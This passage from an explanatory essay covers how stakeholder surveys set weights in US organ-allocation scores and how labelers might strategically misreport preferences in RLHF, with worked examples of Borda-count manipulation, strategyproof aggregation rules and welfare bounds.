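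The group averages reveal much less about differences between rural and urban centres, because the table sorts people by role, not location. If rural staff understated the importance of proximity and urban staff overstated it, the two would largely cancel out, leaving the hospital group's average moderate and close to the other groups' averages. A similar pattern appeared in the lung exercise, where group averages were close on many comparisons but individual answers varied widely within each group. When weighing urgency against survival, some patients and some hospital professionals gave extreme ratings in each direction. Either exaggeration or sincere disagreement about whether to save the sickest or those likely to live longest could produce such answers.

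The direction of the incentives is also unclear. Several people who commented on the heart plans feared that small programmes would lose out if organs travelled further, because only richer programmes can afford the new devices that keep a heart viable on long journeys. A small rural centre might therefore want hearts to stay local, contrary to what Anagnostides and colleagues assume.

In the Karlsruhe experiment, the researchers could identify false reports because they had assigned each participant an ideal point, but nobody knows the true priorities of the 702 people who answered the survey about hearts. Their agreement could reflect honesty, but it could also reflect a shared bias or indifference to a survey that might not change anything. Breaking the answers down by the size and location of each centre would give a better test of honesty, but only while the answers are advisory. Participants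 might behave differently if their answers set the weights directly.

The written comments reveal more about motives. One lung participant argued that survival had to count while the government evaluated transplant centres on it. A kidney patient wanted more priority for hard-to-match patients and mentioned being one. Another commenter, waiting for a lung with a common blood type, had "no problem" with harder-to-match patients going first. These people declared their interests, which someone trying to manipulate the result would probably not do.

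Other comments show that some participants answered a different question from the one on the screen. The lung exercise asked about survival for at least one year, but one participant said they were rating it as if it meant two or three. Others pointed out that a child is also likely to live longer after a transplant, so the instruction to hold everything else equal made little sense to them. Anagnostides and colleagues make the same criticism of the method. Such answers can distort the weights without anyone intending it.

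### Advice instead of votes

The main protection against manipulation is that the answers do not bind anyone. The committee for each organ sets the weights, and it has other information to draw on:

- Written comments come with reasons, which the committee can weigh. The heart committee received 75 in early 2024 and treats the number of comments on each side as relevant but not decisive.
- The committee can compare the answers with the weights implied by existing policy. The liver committee's vice chair described that analysis as a picture of current priorities and the exercise as a picture of what stakeholders think they should be, according to a meeting summary from the OPTN (2023).
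- Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology search thousands of possible policies for weights that achieve the outcomes the committee wants. A national registry then simulates the effects on patients.

The final weight can depart from the reported weights, as it did for priority for children in the lung score. The community exercise gave this priority 22% of the score, and the lung committee's own version gave it 26%. The committee settled on 20% because the optimisation indicated that this would achieve the transplant rate it wanted for children and that a higher weight would add little. Inflating the reported weight to 30% would have gained nothing unless it also persuaded the committee to aim for more transplants for children. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became design features of the optimisation and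 were no longer mainly statements of values.

However, the simulations have to be accurate. They predicted that more lungs would go to patients with blood type O under the new score, but fewer did in the first three months. The prediction was wrong because the model left out the rules that screen for incompatible blood types. The OPTN corrected the policy in September 2023. The correction took less than three months from proposal to implementation, whereas changes to allocation policy had historically taken years.

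Making the answers advisory also moves power to the committee, whose members have stakes of their own. When the liver committee discussed its priorities in 2023, members argued for shorter travel and for giving priority to people of short stature, children, and patients who need a liver and an intestine together. One member thought the existing system served children well. The vice chair said the paediatric stakeholder group would probably disagree, and the chair of the OPTN's paediatric committee pointed out that one child in twenty dies on the waiting list.

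A committee can also interpret the results of the same exercise selectively. The heart committee had already decided to leave post-transplant survival out of the first version of the score, and members took the fact that it received only 6.2% as further support for that decision. But they thought 3.2% looked low for proximity and suggested that it might need more weight to make allocation efficient. Both responses may be sound, since efficiency is partly a technical matter, but they leave participants with little idea of when their answers will count. AI companies that consult the public have similar discretion over how they use the answers.

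### Asking about ends

Anagnostides and colleagues propose asking stakeholders which outcomes they want rather than how much weight each attribute should get. Stakeholders would say, for example, how to trade deaths on the waiting list against years of life after transplant, and a computer would find the policy that best achieves those goals. Few people can predict how raising an attribute's weight from 10 to 15 would affect thousands of patients over several years. The researchers also object to asking people to choose between two patients, because that choice gives no information about a policy's long-term effects on everyone else.

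Some participants in the kidney exercise defended priority for prior living donors as an incentive that would bring in more donors. If that is its purpose, its weight should depend on how many people it persuades to donate, which is an empirical question. Others said that donors had earned it, which is a view about fairness that data cannot replace. The exercise combined both kinds of answer into a single weight.

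The liver exercise partly matched this proposal. When a community member asked whether it included questions about splitting a liver between two patients, staff replied that it was meant to collect views on goals, not specific attributes. Liver committee members also discussed goals. One wanted no increase in deaths on the waiting list, and others suggested treating travel or access for children as constraints, so that a new policy could not make them worse.

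Asking about ends rather than weights would make some misreports harder to plan. A centre can easily guess that a larger weight on proximity will keep organs nearby, but it would have more trouble working out which statement about life years would have the same effect. It could still exaggerate any end that serves its interests, such as equal access across regions. If asked for constraints, it could also overstate the minimum it will accept, much as a bargainer overstates a fallback. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to a choice among ends as much as to one among weights, and Anagnostides and colleagues list it among the objections to their programme. A stronger argument for their proposal is that people would be answering a question they can understand.

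### Where continuous distribution stands

In its first six months, the lung score appeared to succeed on the measures its designers cared about most. Alcorn (2023), in *Briefing to the OPTN Board of Directors on Continuous Distribution of Organs*, reports that transplants rose from 1,387 in the previous six months to 1,543, while removals from the waiting list because of death or severe illness fell from 111 to 82. The median distance between donor and transplant hospital rose from 195 to 353 nautical miles, about as the simulations had predicted. Hospitals and procurement organisations complained that the new pattern of offers was hard to manage.

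Offers made outside the ranking have since disrupted the project. A procurement organisation may skip the list if an organ would otherwise go to waste. This was rare for years, but by 2023 about 19% of all organ allocations were out of sequence. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, began to investigate. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the agency told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until the problem was fixed. In January 2026 HRSA was still reviewing draft remedies. The out-of-sequence share had fallen to 9% by early 2026, but in May Anagnostides and colleagues still described the heart score as under development.

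The lung score remains in use with different weights. The OPTN's board changed them by emergency action in 2026, which HRSA says was meant to make placement more efficient and shorten the distance lungs travel. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to ask for clarification of recent actions on the score. Further changes were open for public comment until 3 July, and HRSA (2026) linked them to a rise in out-of-sequence lung offers since 2023. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation "strongly opposes" the proposal, according to its *OPTN Comment Library*.

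Participants in the 2020 lung exercise ranked efficient placement last. Procurement staff rated it higher than any other group did, and in hindsight they may simply have known more about moving lungs around the country. But their organisations also decide when to bypass the ranking of patients, and an increase in bypassing helped to reopen discussion of the weights.

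## Strategic labelers in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The organ committees could overrule the priorities that participants reported. In RLHF, an algorithm turns labelers' comparisons directly into a score that the language model learns to raise, so a labeler's misreports can affect the model without a committee's approval.

### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually assume that labelers' choices between two answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer $a$ a score $r(a)$ and sets the probability that a labeler picks $a$ over $b$ at

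$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%.

The developers then train a second neural network, the reward model, to give scores that make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The reward model can also score answers that no labeler has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The result is a policy, meaning the model's probability of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

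The reward model gives each answer a single score, as if all the labelers had the same preferences. When their preferences differ, fitting the model to their pooled choices amounts to taking a vote on the answers.

### Pooled comparisons as a Borda count

The voting rule in this election is the Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed. Under this rule, an answer gets one point from a voter for every other answer that the voter ranks below it. The link is easiest to see when labelers compare every pair of answers equally often. The best-fitting scores then satisfy, for each answer $a$,

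$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \text{the total share of comparisons that } a \text{ wins}.$$

The left-hand side is the model's predicted total, which is larger for answers with higher scores. Ranking answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, as the Borda count does.

Suppose five labelers compare four answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Now let one of the two who like B best pretend that A is the worst answer:

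| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points with honest reports | **13** | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Points when one labeler reports B, C, D, A | 11 | **12** | 6 | 1 |

The labeler makes its favourite, B, win by ranking A, the only serious rival, below two answers that it considers worse than A. Three of the five labelers still prefer A to B and report this in their comparisons, but B now has the highest score.

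Honest labelers can lose out too, because the Borda count gives little extra weight to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of low-income students, a minority who care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants (federal grants for students in financial need). The learned scores give too little weight to how much this information matters to them. Such a minority could compensate by burying a rival answer, which means ranking it lower than they honestly would, so labelers who misreport do not necessarily have too much influence already.

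Real labelers, however, do not rank a short list of answers. An and Du relay a warning that a language model can produce an unlimited number of answers and that the model changes while developers collect the data. A labeler who wants to influence the model would do better to favor a general feature, such as a warmer tone, in every comparison where it appears.

### One labeler against the rest

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labelers who do this. Each of $k$ labelers compares $n$ fixed pairs of answers. Each answer has a list of known features $\phi(a)$, and labeler $i$ values it at

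$$r_i(a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(a),$$

the sum of its features multiplied by the labeler's weights $\theta_i$. These are goal weights, except that they can be negative and need not add up to 100. An honest labeler chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with its true weights, and a strategic one chooses as if it had other weights. What labelers care about is the final policy. The developer wants the policy with the highest social welfare.

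Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate two existing methods designed for people who disagree. With plenty of data, Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the sum of the reported utilities. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of whoever does worst. Suppose there are two possible answers. The first has half a unit of detail and half a unit of warmth, and the second has three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, so its true weights are (1, 0), but it reports (1, −1), as if it disliked warmth:

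| Method | Labeler 2's weights | Utilities of labelers 1 and 2 if both are honest | Utilities if labeler 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Social Welfare | (0, 1) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.375 |

Both methods choose the first answer when the labelers are honest and the second when labeler 1 lies. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the lie makes labeler 1 appear to be the one worst off under the first answer, so the method favors labeler 1 at labeler 2's expense.

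The damage can be far greater than the liar's gain. In another of their constructions, a single labeler ruins the outcome by claiming to care about a feature that nobody values. Here is a version with eleven labelers, in which no set of weights can have a length above 10:

- Ten labelers care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about humour, also with a weight of 1.
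- The first answer has 0.99 units of accuracy. The second has 0.1 units of humour and 0.995 units of some irrelevant feature, such as mentions of the weather.
- With honest reports, the first answer wins by a total of 9.9 to 0.1.
- If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the weather, with a weight of 10, the second answer wins by 9.95 to 9.9.

The liar only wants a slightly funnier answer and gains 0.1, but the others together lose 9.9, which is almost as bad as deliberate sabotage.

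Labelers who can only pick one of two answers can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the same way every time, because in the Bradley–Terry model more consistent choices indicate a stronger preference. A labeler with a weight of 1 on a feature picks the answer with one more unit of it 73% of the time, while a labeler with a weight of 10 picks the other answer only about once in 22,000 comparisons. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), if every labeler is completely consistent, they can lie about which answer they prefer but not about how strongly, and RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule.

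The construction also depends on the honest labelers having mild preferences compared with the maximum weight. If the developer capped all weights at 1, the eleventh labeler could add less than one point to the second answer, and accuracy would win easily. A cap would prevent this failure, but it would also reduce the influence of people whose preferences really are strong, such as the students who need to know about grants.

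### Why honesty can cost all but 1/k of the welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case reach only $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare, however much data it has.

Suppose ten labelers each have a favourite answer that they value at 1 and the others value at 0. All ten value a compromise answer at 0.99, so choosing it gives a total utility of 9.9. Drawing one labeler at random and using their favourite is strategyproof, but it gives a total utility of 1, about a tenth of the compromise's total.

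For deterministic methods, the proof turns each voting problem into an RLHF problem where every labeler values its first choice at 1, its second choice at just under 1 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof RLHF method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem must either be a dictatorship or have at most two possible outcomes.

- Under a dictatorship, the other $k-1$ labelers might all have the dictator's second choice as their favourite. The dictator's own favourite then has a total value of about 1, whereas its second choice has a total value of about $k$.
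- If only two answers can ever win, everybody might agree that both are nearly worthless.

The March 2025 preprint's argument about methods that use chance is incomplete because it describes them as mixtures of dictatorships and duples (rules with only two possible outcomes). Gibbard's theorem allows any unilateral rule in place of a dictatorship. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's report, but it need not select that person's favourite. One method of this kind draws a labeler at random and flips a coin between that labeler's top two answers. No labeler can gain by misreporting, and in the example with ten labelers the method selects the compromise half the time and reaches 55% of the best possible welfare.

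The published example does not establish the bound of $1/k$, but a different example suggests that the bound is correct. Each of ten labelers has 99 private answers, all worth between 0.99 and 1 to that labeler and nothing to the others, and the shared compromise is placed at random among them. A rule that uses only one labeler's report cannot distinguish the compromise from that labeler's private answers, so it picks the compromise 1% of the time on average. Duples rarely include the compromise, because there are 991 answers. Welfare falls to about 11% of the best possible, and it approaches 10% as the number of private answers grows.

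This worst case arises only when labelers agree on a compromise but have entirely different favourites. If most of them had the same favourite, drawing one labeler at random would do little harm. Still, a developer who consults many groups to find common ground is in a situation much like the worst case.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the problem, much as single-peaked preferences made the median strategyproof. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates that it starts from. It has five steps:

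1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make that labeler's choices most probable.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeler's choices. It shrinks as the labeler makes more comparisons.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median on every feature. Do this for all possible picks, which gives a whole set of possible medians.
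4. Give each policy the lowest value it would have under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

The guarantee requires the achievable outcomes to form a box, meaning that the policy can set the average level of each feature anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, whatever the levels of the other features. With perfect data, the algorithm then takes a majority vote on each feature, setting it to its maximum if the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. A labeler who wants more warmth can do no better than report a positive weight on warmth, and that report has no effect on the level of detail.

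Without a box, this argument fails. Return to the two answers that offer either some detail and some warmth, or more detail and no warmth, and suppose that three labelers have these weights:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| *Median* | *0.6* | *0.4* |

The median weights give the first answer a value of 0.5 and the second 0.45, so the first wins. Labeler 1 values them at 0.7 and 0.75 and therefore prefers the second. If Labeler 1 claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0, the first answer's value drops to 0.3, and the second wins.

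Language models face many such choices. An answer can't be both as brief and as thorough as possible, and refusing to explain something dangerous is safer but less helpful. The possible ways to divide 100 points among helpfulness, safety and privacy don't form a box either, because each point given to one goal has to come from another. The assumption therefore excludes the trade-offs that stakeholders are most likely to disagree about.

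### What the two error bounds promise

With limited data, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Let $d$ be the number of features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, labeler $i$ can gain at most about

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{d/n}$$

by lying. The coverage number $\kappa_i$ is low if the labeler's pairs of answers reveal a lot about every policy that could result. If warmth hardly varied in those pairs, the algorithm would know little about how the labeler feels about warmth, and $\kappa_i$ would be high. Standard guarantees for RLHF need good coverage only of the best policy. This one needs it for all policies, because a lie could lead to any of them. Labelers cannot change $\kappa_i$ themselves, since it depends on the pairs they receive and not on their choices.

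The remaining lies mostly do no harm. A labeler who likes a feature may exaggerate how much, so that estimation errors don't make the preference look like a dislike. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that their guarantee for social welfare still holds when labelers do this. It limits the loss, compared with the best policy, to about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and the second from having limited data. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second from growing when the number of labelers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons.

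These requirements are hard to meet. With ten features and 100 comparisons per labeler, as many as some of the Pittsburgh participants made, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.32. With 1,000 features, each labeler would need to make 10,000 comparisons to reach the same figure.

The first term is also too optimistic. The preprint's proof assumes that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as more labelers join, which is true only if the two are equal in the population. Suppose 60% of people mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% love it, with a weight of 4. The average weight is +1, so welfare is highest when the feature is at its maximum. The median is −1, so the algorithm sets the feature to its minimum, and adding labelers in the same proportions doesn't change this. A minority with strong preferences, like the students who need information about grants, can thus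 lose under the strategyproof method as well as under ordinary RLHF.

The preprint has no experiments, and the abstract of the conference version mentions none. The method assumes that labelers' utilities are weighted sums of known features, whereas a language model's reward model is a neural network. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of reward function to future work.

### Limiting manipulation by the size of the group

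Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, accept that people may gain by lying, but limit how often a group can make its favourite answer appear. They want each answer to appear roughly in proportion to the share of people who like it best, so that a group's influence depends on its size.

Drawing a labeler at random would achieve this exactly, but pooled comparisons do not always show how many labelers have each answer as their favourite. If half the labelers rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Yet A is the favourite of half the labelers in the first case and of none in the second.

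The comparisons do put a ceiling on each group's size. If only 40% of labelers prefer B to A, at most 40% can have B as their favourite. For each answer, Kim and colleagues take its worst result against any other answer,

$$u_a = \min_{b \neq a} \Pr(a \text{ beats } b),$$

and give it the probability $u_a / \sum_b u_b$. In the example with five labelers, A's worst result is 60%, B's is 40%, and C and D each lose every comparison with some other answer. The model therefore gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, matching the shares of labelers who like each best. When one labeler buries A below C and D, none of these worst results changes, so the lie that reversed the Borda count has no effect.

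In general, a group that makes up a share $w$ of the labelers cannot raise the probability of its favourite answer above $(w+1)/2$ by lying. This limit is loose, since it would let a group of 20% reach 60%. The limit tightens to one half for a group of no more than half the labelers if its favourite also loses to some other answer in at least half of the comparisons between the two.

Because the rule isn't strategyproof, the $1/k$ bound does not apply to it. In the example with ten private favourites and one compromise, the rule picks the compromise 47% of the time and reaches about 53% of the best welfare. A labeler who falsely ranked the compromise low would raise the probability of their own favourite from 5.3% to 5.6%, but lower the compromise's to 44%. A labeler who values the compromise at 0.99 would be worse off. But the limit covers only first choices, so it does not rule out a lie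 that makes a group's second choice more likely.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, simulating groups that lied about their preferences. On average, lying made RLHF 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose a group's favourite film. The increase was only 0.09 points under a version of the new rule that leans slightly towards widely preferred films. People preferred the basic rule's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

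They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer questions about favourite colours for 1,000 simulated people. The tuned model's answers beat the original model's in 62% of comparisons, compared with 86% when the researchers used DPO. The answers were still far from proportional, as the most underrepresented colour appeared at only 9% of the rate that would match its share of supporters. With DPO, that figure was zero. The researchers did not test whether groups could manipulate the language model by lying.

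### Giving accurate labelers more influence

Another approach is to change the labelers' weights during training. *Online learning from strategic human feedback in LLM fine-tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes this for a system that takes feedback from labelers one after another and combines it in a weighted average. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the method is meant to identify the most accurate labeler over time, and it adjusts the weights so that labelers benefit from telling the truth.

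A simple scheme of this kind might give three labelers equal influence at first and halve the weight of anyone whose answer proves wrong. After one mistake, the labeler who made it would have 20% of the influence and the others 40% each. A labeler might still gain from a lie in the current decision but would have less influence over every later one.

Weighting labelers by accuracy requires some way to find out who was right. A developer can run a program to check whether it works, but cannot check whether a warm answer is better than a detailed one. If the developer treated the majority's view as correct, honest dissenters would lose influence, and labelers would gain by guessing that view. Weighting by accuracy is therefore better suited to questions of fact than to priorities. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan assume labelers try to influence the estimated scores,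 whereas real labelers would presumably care about how the trained model behaves.

### Evidence from real labelers

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published evidence that labelers misreport to steer a language model. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention it as a possibility, and An and Du list resistance to strategic labelers among the field's open problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says that labelers may be strategic, ideologically motivated, or inattentive, and discusses paying them for truthful answers.

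There is much better evidence that people's answers are unstable than that they are strategic. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in wording.

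Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57% of these cases to people having no real opinion and 32% to people forming one on the spot. Strategic misreporting is unlikely to explain such cases, since someone trying to steer a model would have no reason to rate the same greeting both 10 and 100.

The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, which pulls the overall average down. The raters' ideology and other personal traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, which counts against reading the low ratings as a campaign to make models more permissive.

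These tests look for inconsistency, and a strategic labeler would probably be very consistent, so the results don't show that labelers are honest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who used such a filter to improve data quality would keep any labeler who pushed the same preference in every comparison, and that labeler would have more influence in the smaller pool.

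## Deciding query by query, or by a randomly drawn person

Labelers in RLHF can gain influence by exaggerating how strongly they prefer an answer. An aggregation rule could prevent this by counting only which answer each person prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Zachary Wojtowicz, Michelle Si, Finale Doshi-Velez and Ariel Procaccia, August 2026) describes a family of such rules for AI models.

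### A model's impact

In their framework, a query is a request with two possible answers. Each answer has a list of features, and each person's utility is a weighted sum of them, as in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Let $\alpha_z$ be the features of the first answer to query $z$ minus those of the second, and let $\theta_n$ be person $n$'s weights. Person $n$ then gains $\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n$ whenever the model gives the first answer instead of the second. A model with weights $\theta$ gives the first answer with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)$, where $\sigma(x)=e^x/(1+e^x)$.

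The model's impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

averaged over the queries the model will meet. It shows how much more of each feature people get from the model than from a coin flip between the two answers. If we measure person $n$'s utility from the same coin flip, it is

$$U_n = \theta_n\cdot\psi(\theta),$$

because $\theta_n$ is the same for every query and we can take it outside the average. Utility is therefore linear in the impact, although it is not linear in the model's own weights. One consequence is that a lottery between two models is worth exactly the average of what the two are worth.

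Suppose a chatbot receives two equally common queries and can answer each fully or cautiously. On query 1, about clearing a drain, the full answer has two more units of helpfulness and one fewer of safety than the cautious answer. On query 2, about mixing pesticides, the full answer has one more unit of helpfulness and two fewer of safety.

| | Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Gain from a full answer to query 1 | Gain from a full answer to query 2 |
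|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | (3, 1) | +5 | +1 |
| Users | (1, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| Regulator | (1, 3) | −1 | −5 |
| *Total* | | *+5* | *−5* |

A model that answers query 1 fully and query 2 cautiously has an impact of (0.25, 0.25). It is worth 1 to the developer, 0.5 to the users and 1 to the regulator, and no other model has a higher total.

A rule that maximises total reported utility would choose this model if everyone were honest. But the regulator can multiply its weights by ten and report (10, 30), which changes the total on query 1 from +5 to −4. The model then answers both queries cautiously. The regulator's utility rises to 1.5, and the developer's falls to −1.5, well below what the developer would get from a coin flip.

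### The menu principle

Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a principle that Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg used in 1990: a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person always gets their favourite outcome from a menu that depends only on everyone else's reports.

If people cannot change their own menus and each gets their favourite item, the rule is strategyproof, because a misreport can only replace that favourite with something else on the menu. Conversely, every strategyproof rule can be described this way, with a person's menu being everything they could bring about by varying their own report. An honest report must get them the best item on that menu, since otherwise they would gain by sending the report that does.

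The rule that maximises total utility fails this test because the regulator could misreport its priorities to get caution on both queries, which it prefers to the result of reporting honestly.

A majority vote on each query passes the test. The developer cannot change the result on query 2, where the users and the regulator both want caution, but its vote decides query 1, where they disagree. Its menu therefore has two models, one that is cautious on both queries and one that answers only query 1 fully. It gets the second, which it prefers. The regulator can decide only query 2, and it gets the caution it wants there. The users have the deciding vote on both queries and get their favourite of all four combinations.

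Designing rules directly from menus is hard because the same outcome has to be each person's favourite from their own menu. Wojtowicz and colleagues call a complete list of the strategyproof rules a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options, so they look for families of rules that are easier to describe.

### Voting on each query

The first family is voting by issues, as Nehring and Puppe called it in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*. Each person has a vote $s_{z,n}$ on each query, which is $+1$ if they prefer the first answer and $-1$ if they prefer the second. For each query, the designer chooses in advance a function $f_z$ that turns the votes into a number between $-1$ (always the second answer) and $+1$ (always the first). It must respect unanimous votes, and switching a vote to the first answer must never make that answer less likely. Person $n$'s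 utility is then

$$U_n = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,(\alpha_z\cdot\theta_n)\big].$$

Each query contributes a separate term, so a person does best by voting for the answer they prefer on every query. The regulator's report of (10, 30) produces the same votes as (1, 3), so it changes nothing. To change a vote, the regulator would have to vote against its own preference on some query.

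The function can differ between queries. A designer could use a simple majority on questions of style, require two thirds of the votes for a full answer to a dangerous request, or count the regulator's vote twice on safety. The rule stays strategyproof as long as these choices do not depend on the reports.

In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied an older version of the problem, in which voters choose any subset of a list of objects. They assumed that preferences are separable, meaning that whether someone wants an object does not depend on which others the group chooses. Under this assumption, they proved that the only strategyproof rules that leave every subset possible are those that decide each object by a separate vote. The formula for $U_n$ makes the same assumption, since the value of an answer to one query never depends on the answers to others.

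Voting by issues requires only that each query can be answered either way, regardless of how the others are answered. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs, by contrast, requires a policy that can raise helpfulness without lowering safety, and neither query here allows that.

### Random dictatorship and a single model

If $f_z$ is the weighted average of the votes, $\sum_n \lambda_n s_{z,n}$, the model gives each answer in proportion to its weighted share of the votes. This has the same impact as a random dictatorship that draws person $n$ with probability $\lambda_n$, whether it uses that person's ideal model for everything or draws a new person for each query. Gibbard's 1977 theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only efficient strategyproof lottery rule when preferences are unrestricted, but linear preferences are a narrower class and also allow other kinds of voting by issues.

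In the example, a random draw with equal weights gives a full answer to query 1 two thirds of the time and to query 2 one third of the time. The developer and the regulator each get a utility of 0.33 and the users get 0.17, for a total of 0.83, compared with 2.5 under majority voting. The total is so much lower here because the draw often follows the developer on query 2 or the regulator on query 1, where each cares least and the other side cares most.

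A developer could run the lottery by training a separate model for each person and picking one at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one fixed model can usually replace them all. Every impact in the interior of the feasible set is produced by exactly one set of model weights (ignoring weights that make no difference to any query), and a model can come as close as desired to impacts on the boundary.

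In the example, we need weights that give a full answer with probability 2/3 on query 1 and 1/3 on query 2. The weights $(a, b)$ must satisfy

$$2a - b = \ln 2, \qquad a - 2b = -\ln 2,$$

so both are $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Multiplying them by ten gives the majority's choice 99.9% of the time on each query.

The fixed model gives each person the same expected utility as the lottery, but not necessarily the same answers. Suppose we add a third, equally common query on which the first answer has one more unit of both helpfulness and safety. Everyone wants that answer, so the lottery always gives it. The equivalent single model has weights of about 1.145 on both helpfulness and safety, and gives that answer only 91% of the time. The other 9% of the time, it gives an answer nobody wants. It makes up for this by giving a full answer 76% of the time on query 1 and 24% of the time on query 2, which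 leaves each of the three people with the same expected utility as under the lottery.

### The price of ignoring how much people care

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot as a city guide. One uses a wheelchair and values mentions of step-free routes at 150. The other 99 find them a slight nuisance and value them at −1 each. Always mentioning the routes gives a total utility 25.5 higher than deciding by coin flip. If a randomly drawn person decides, the chatbot mentions the routes 1% of the time, and the total is about 25 lower than with a coin flip. Under a majority vote, the chatbot never mentions them.

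Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that no random dictatorship, whatever probabilities it uses, can guarantee any positive fraction of the best social welfare when there are at least two independent features and more than one person's utility counts. By contrast, with $k$ labelers and no answer worth less than zero to anyone, a random draw achieves at least $1/k$ of the best welfare. That guarantee fails in Wojtowicz and colleagues' setting because people can end up worse off than under a coin flip.

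The loss is small when people's weights are close to the group's average. It is at most the average distance between a person's weights and the group's average, multiplied by the largest distance between any two feasible impacts.

A designer worried about a minority with strong preferences could instead maximise total utility while keeping everyone above a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. The minimum would protect the wheelchair user, but people could again gain by hiding an interest that the model already serves well, as the developer did under the Nash product.

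### Evidence from four datasets

To see how much welfare a random draw loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used four collections of human choices between two options:

- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, usually about 400 times each. Five features described the patients, such as years waiting and life-years gained.
- The food data come from the 412 Food Rescue project in Pittsburgh, with 19 participants who made 45 choices each.
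- The trolley problems come from Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare.
- In the Community Alignment dataset, people from five countries compared answers from language models. The analysis covers 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each, and describes the answers by 15 features.

They estimated each person's weights from that person's choices, then compared an equal-chance random dictatorship with the model that maximises total utility:

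| Dataset | Welfare lost by the random draw | Average majority margin | Accuracy of the fitted weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

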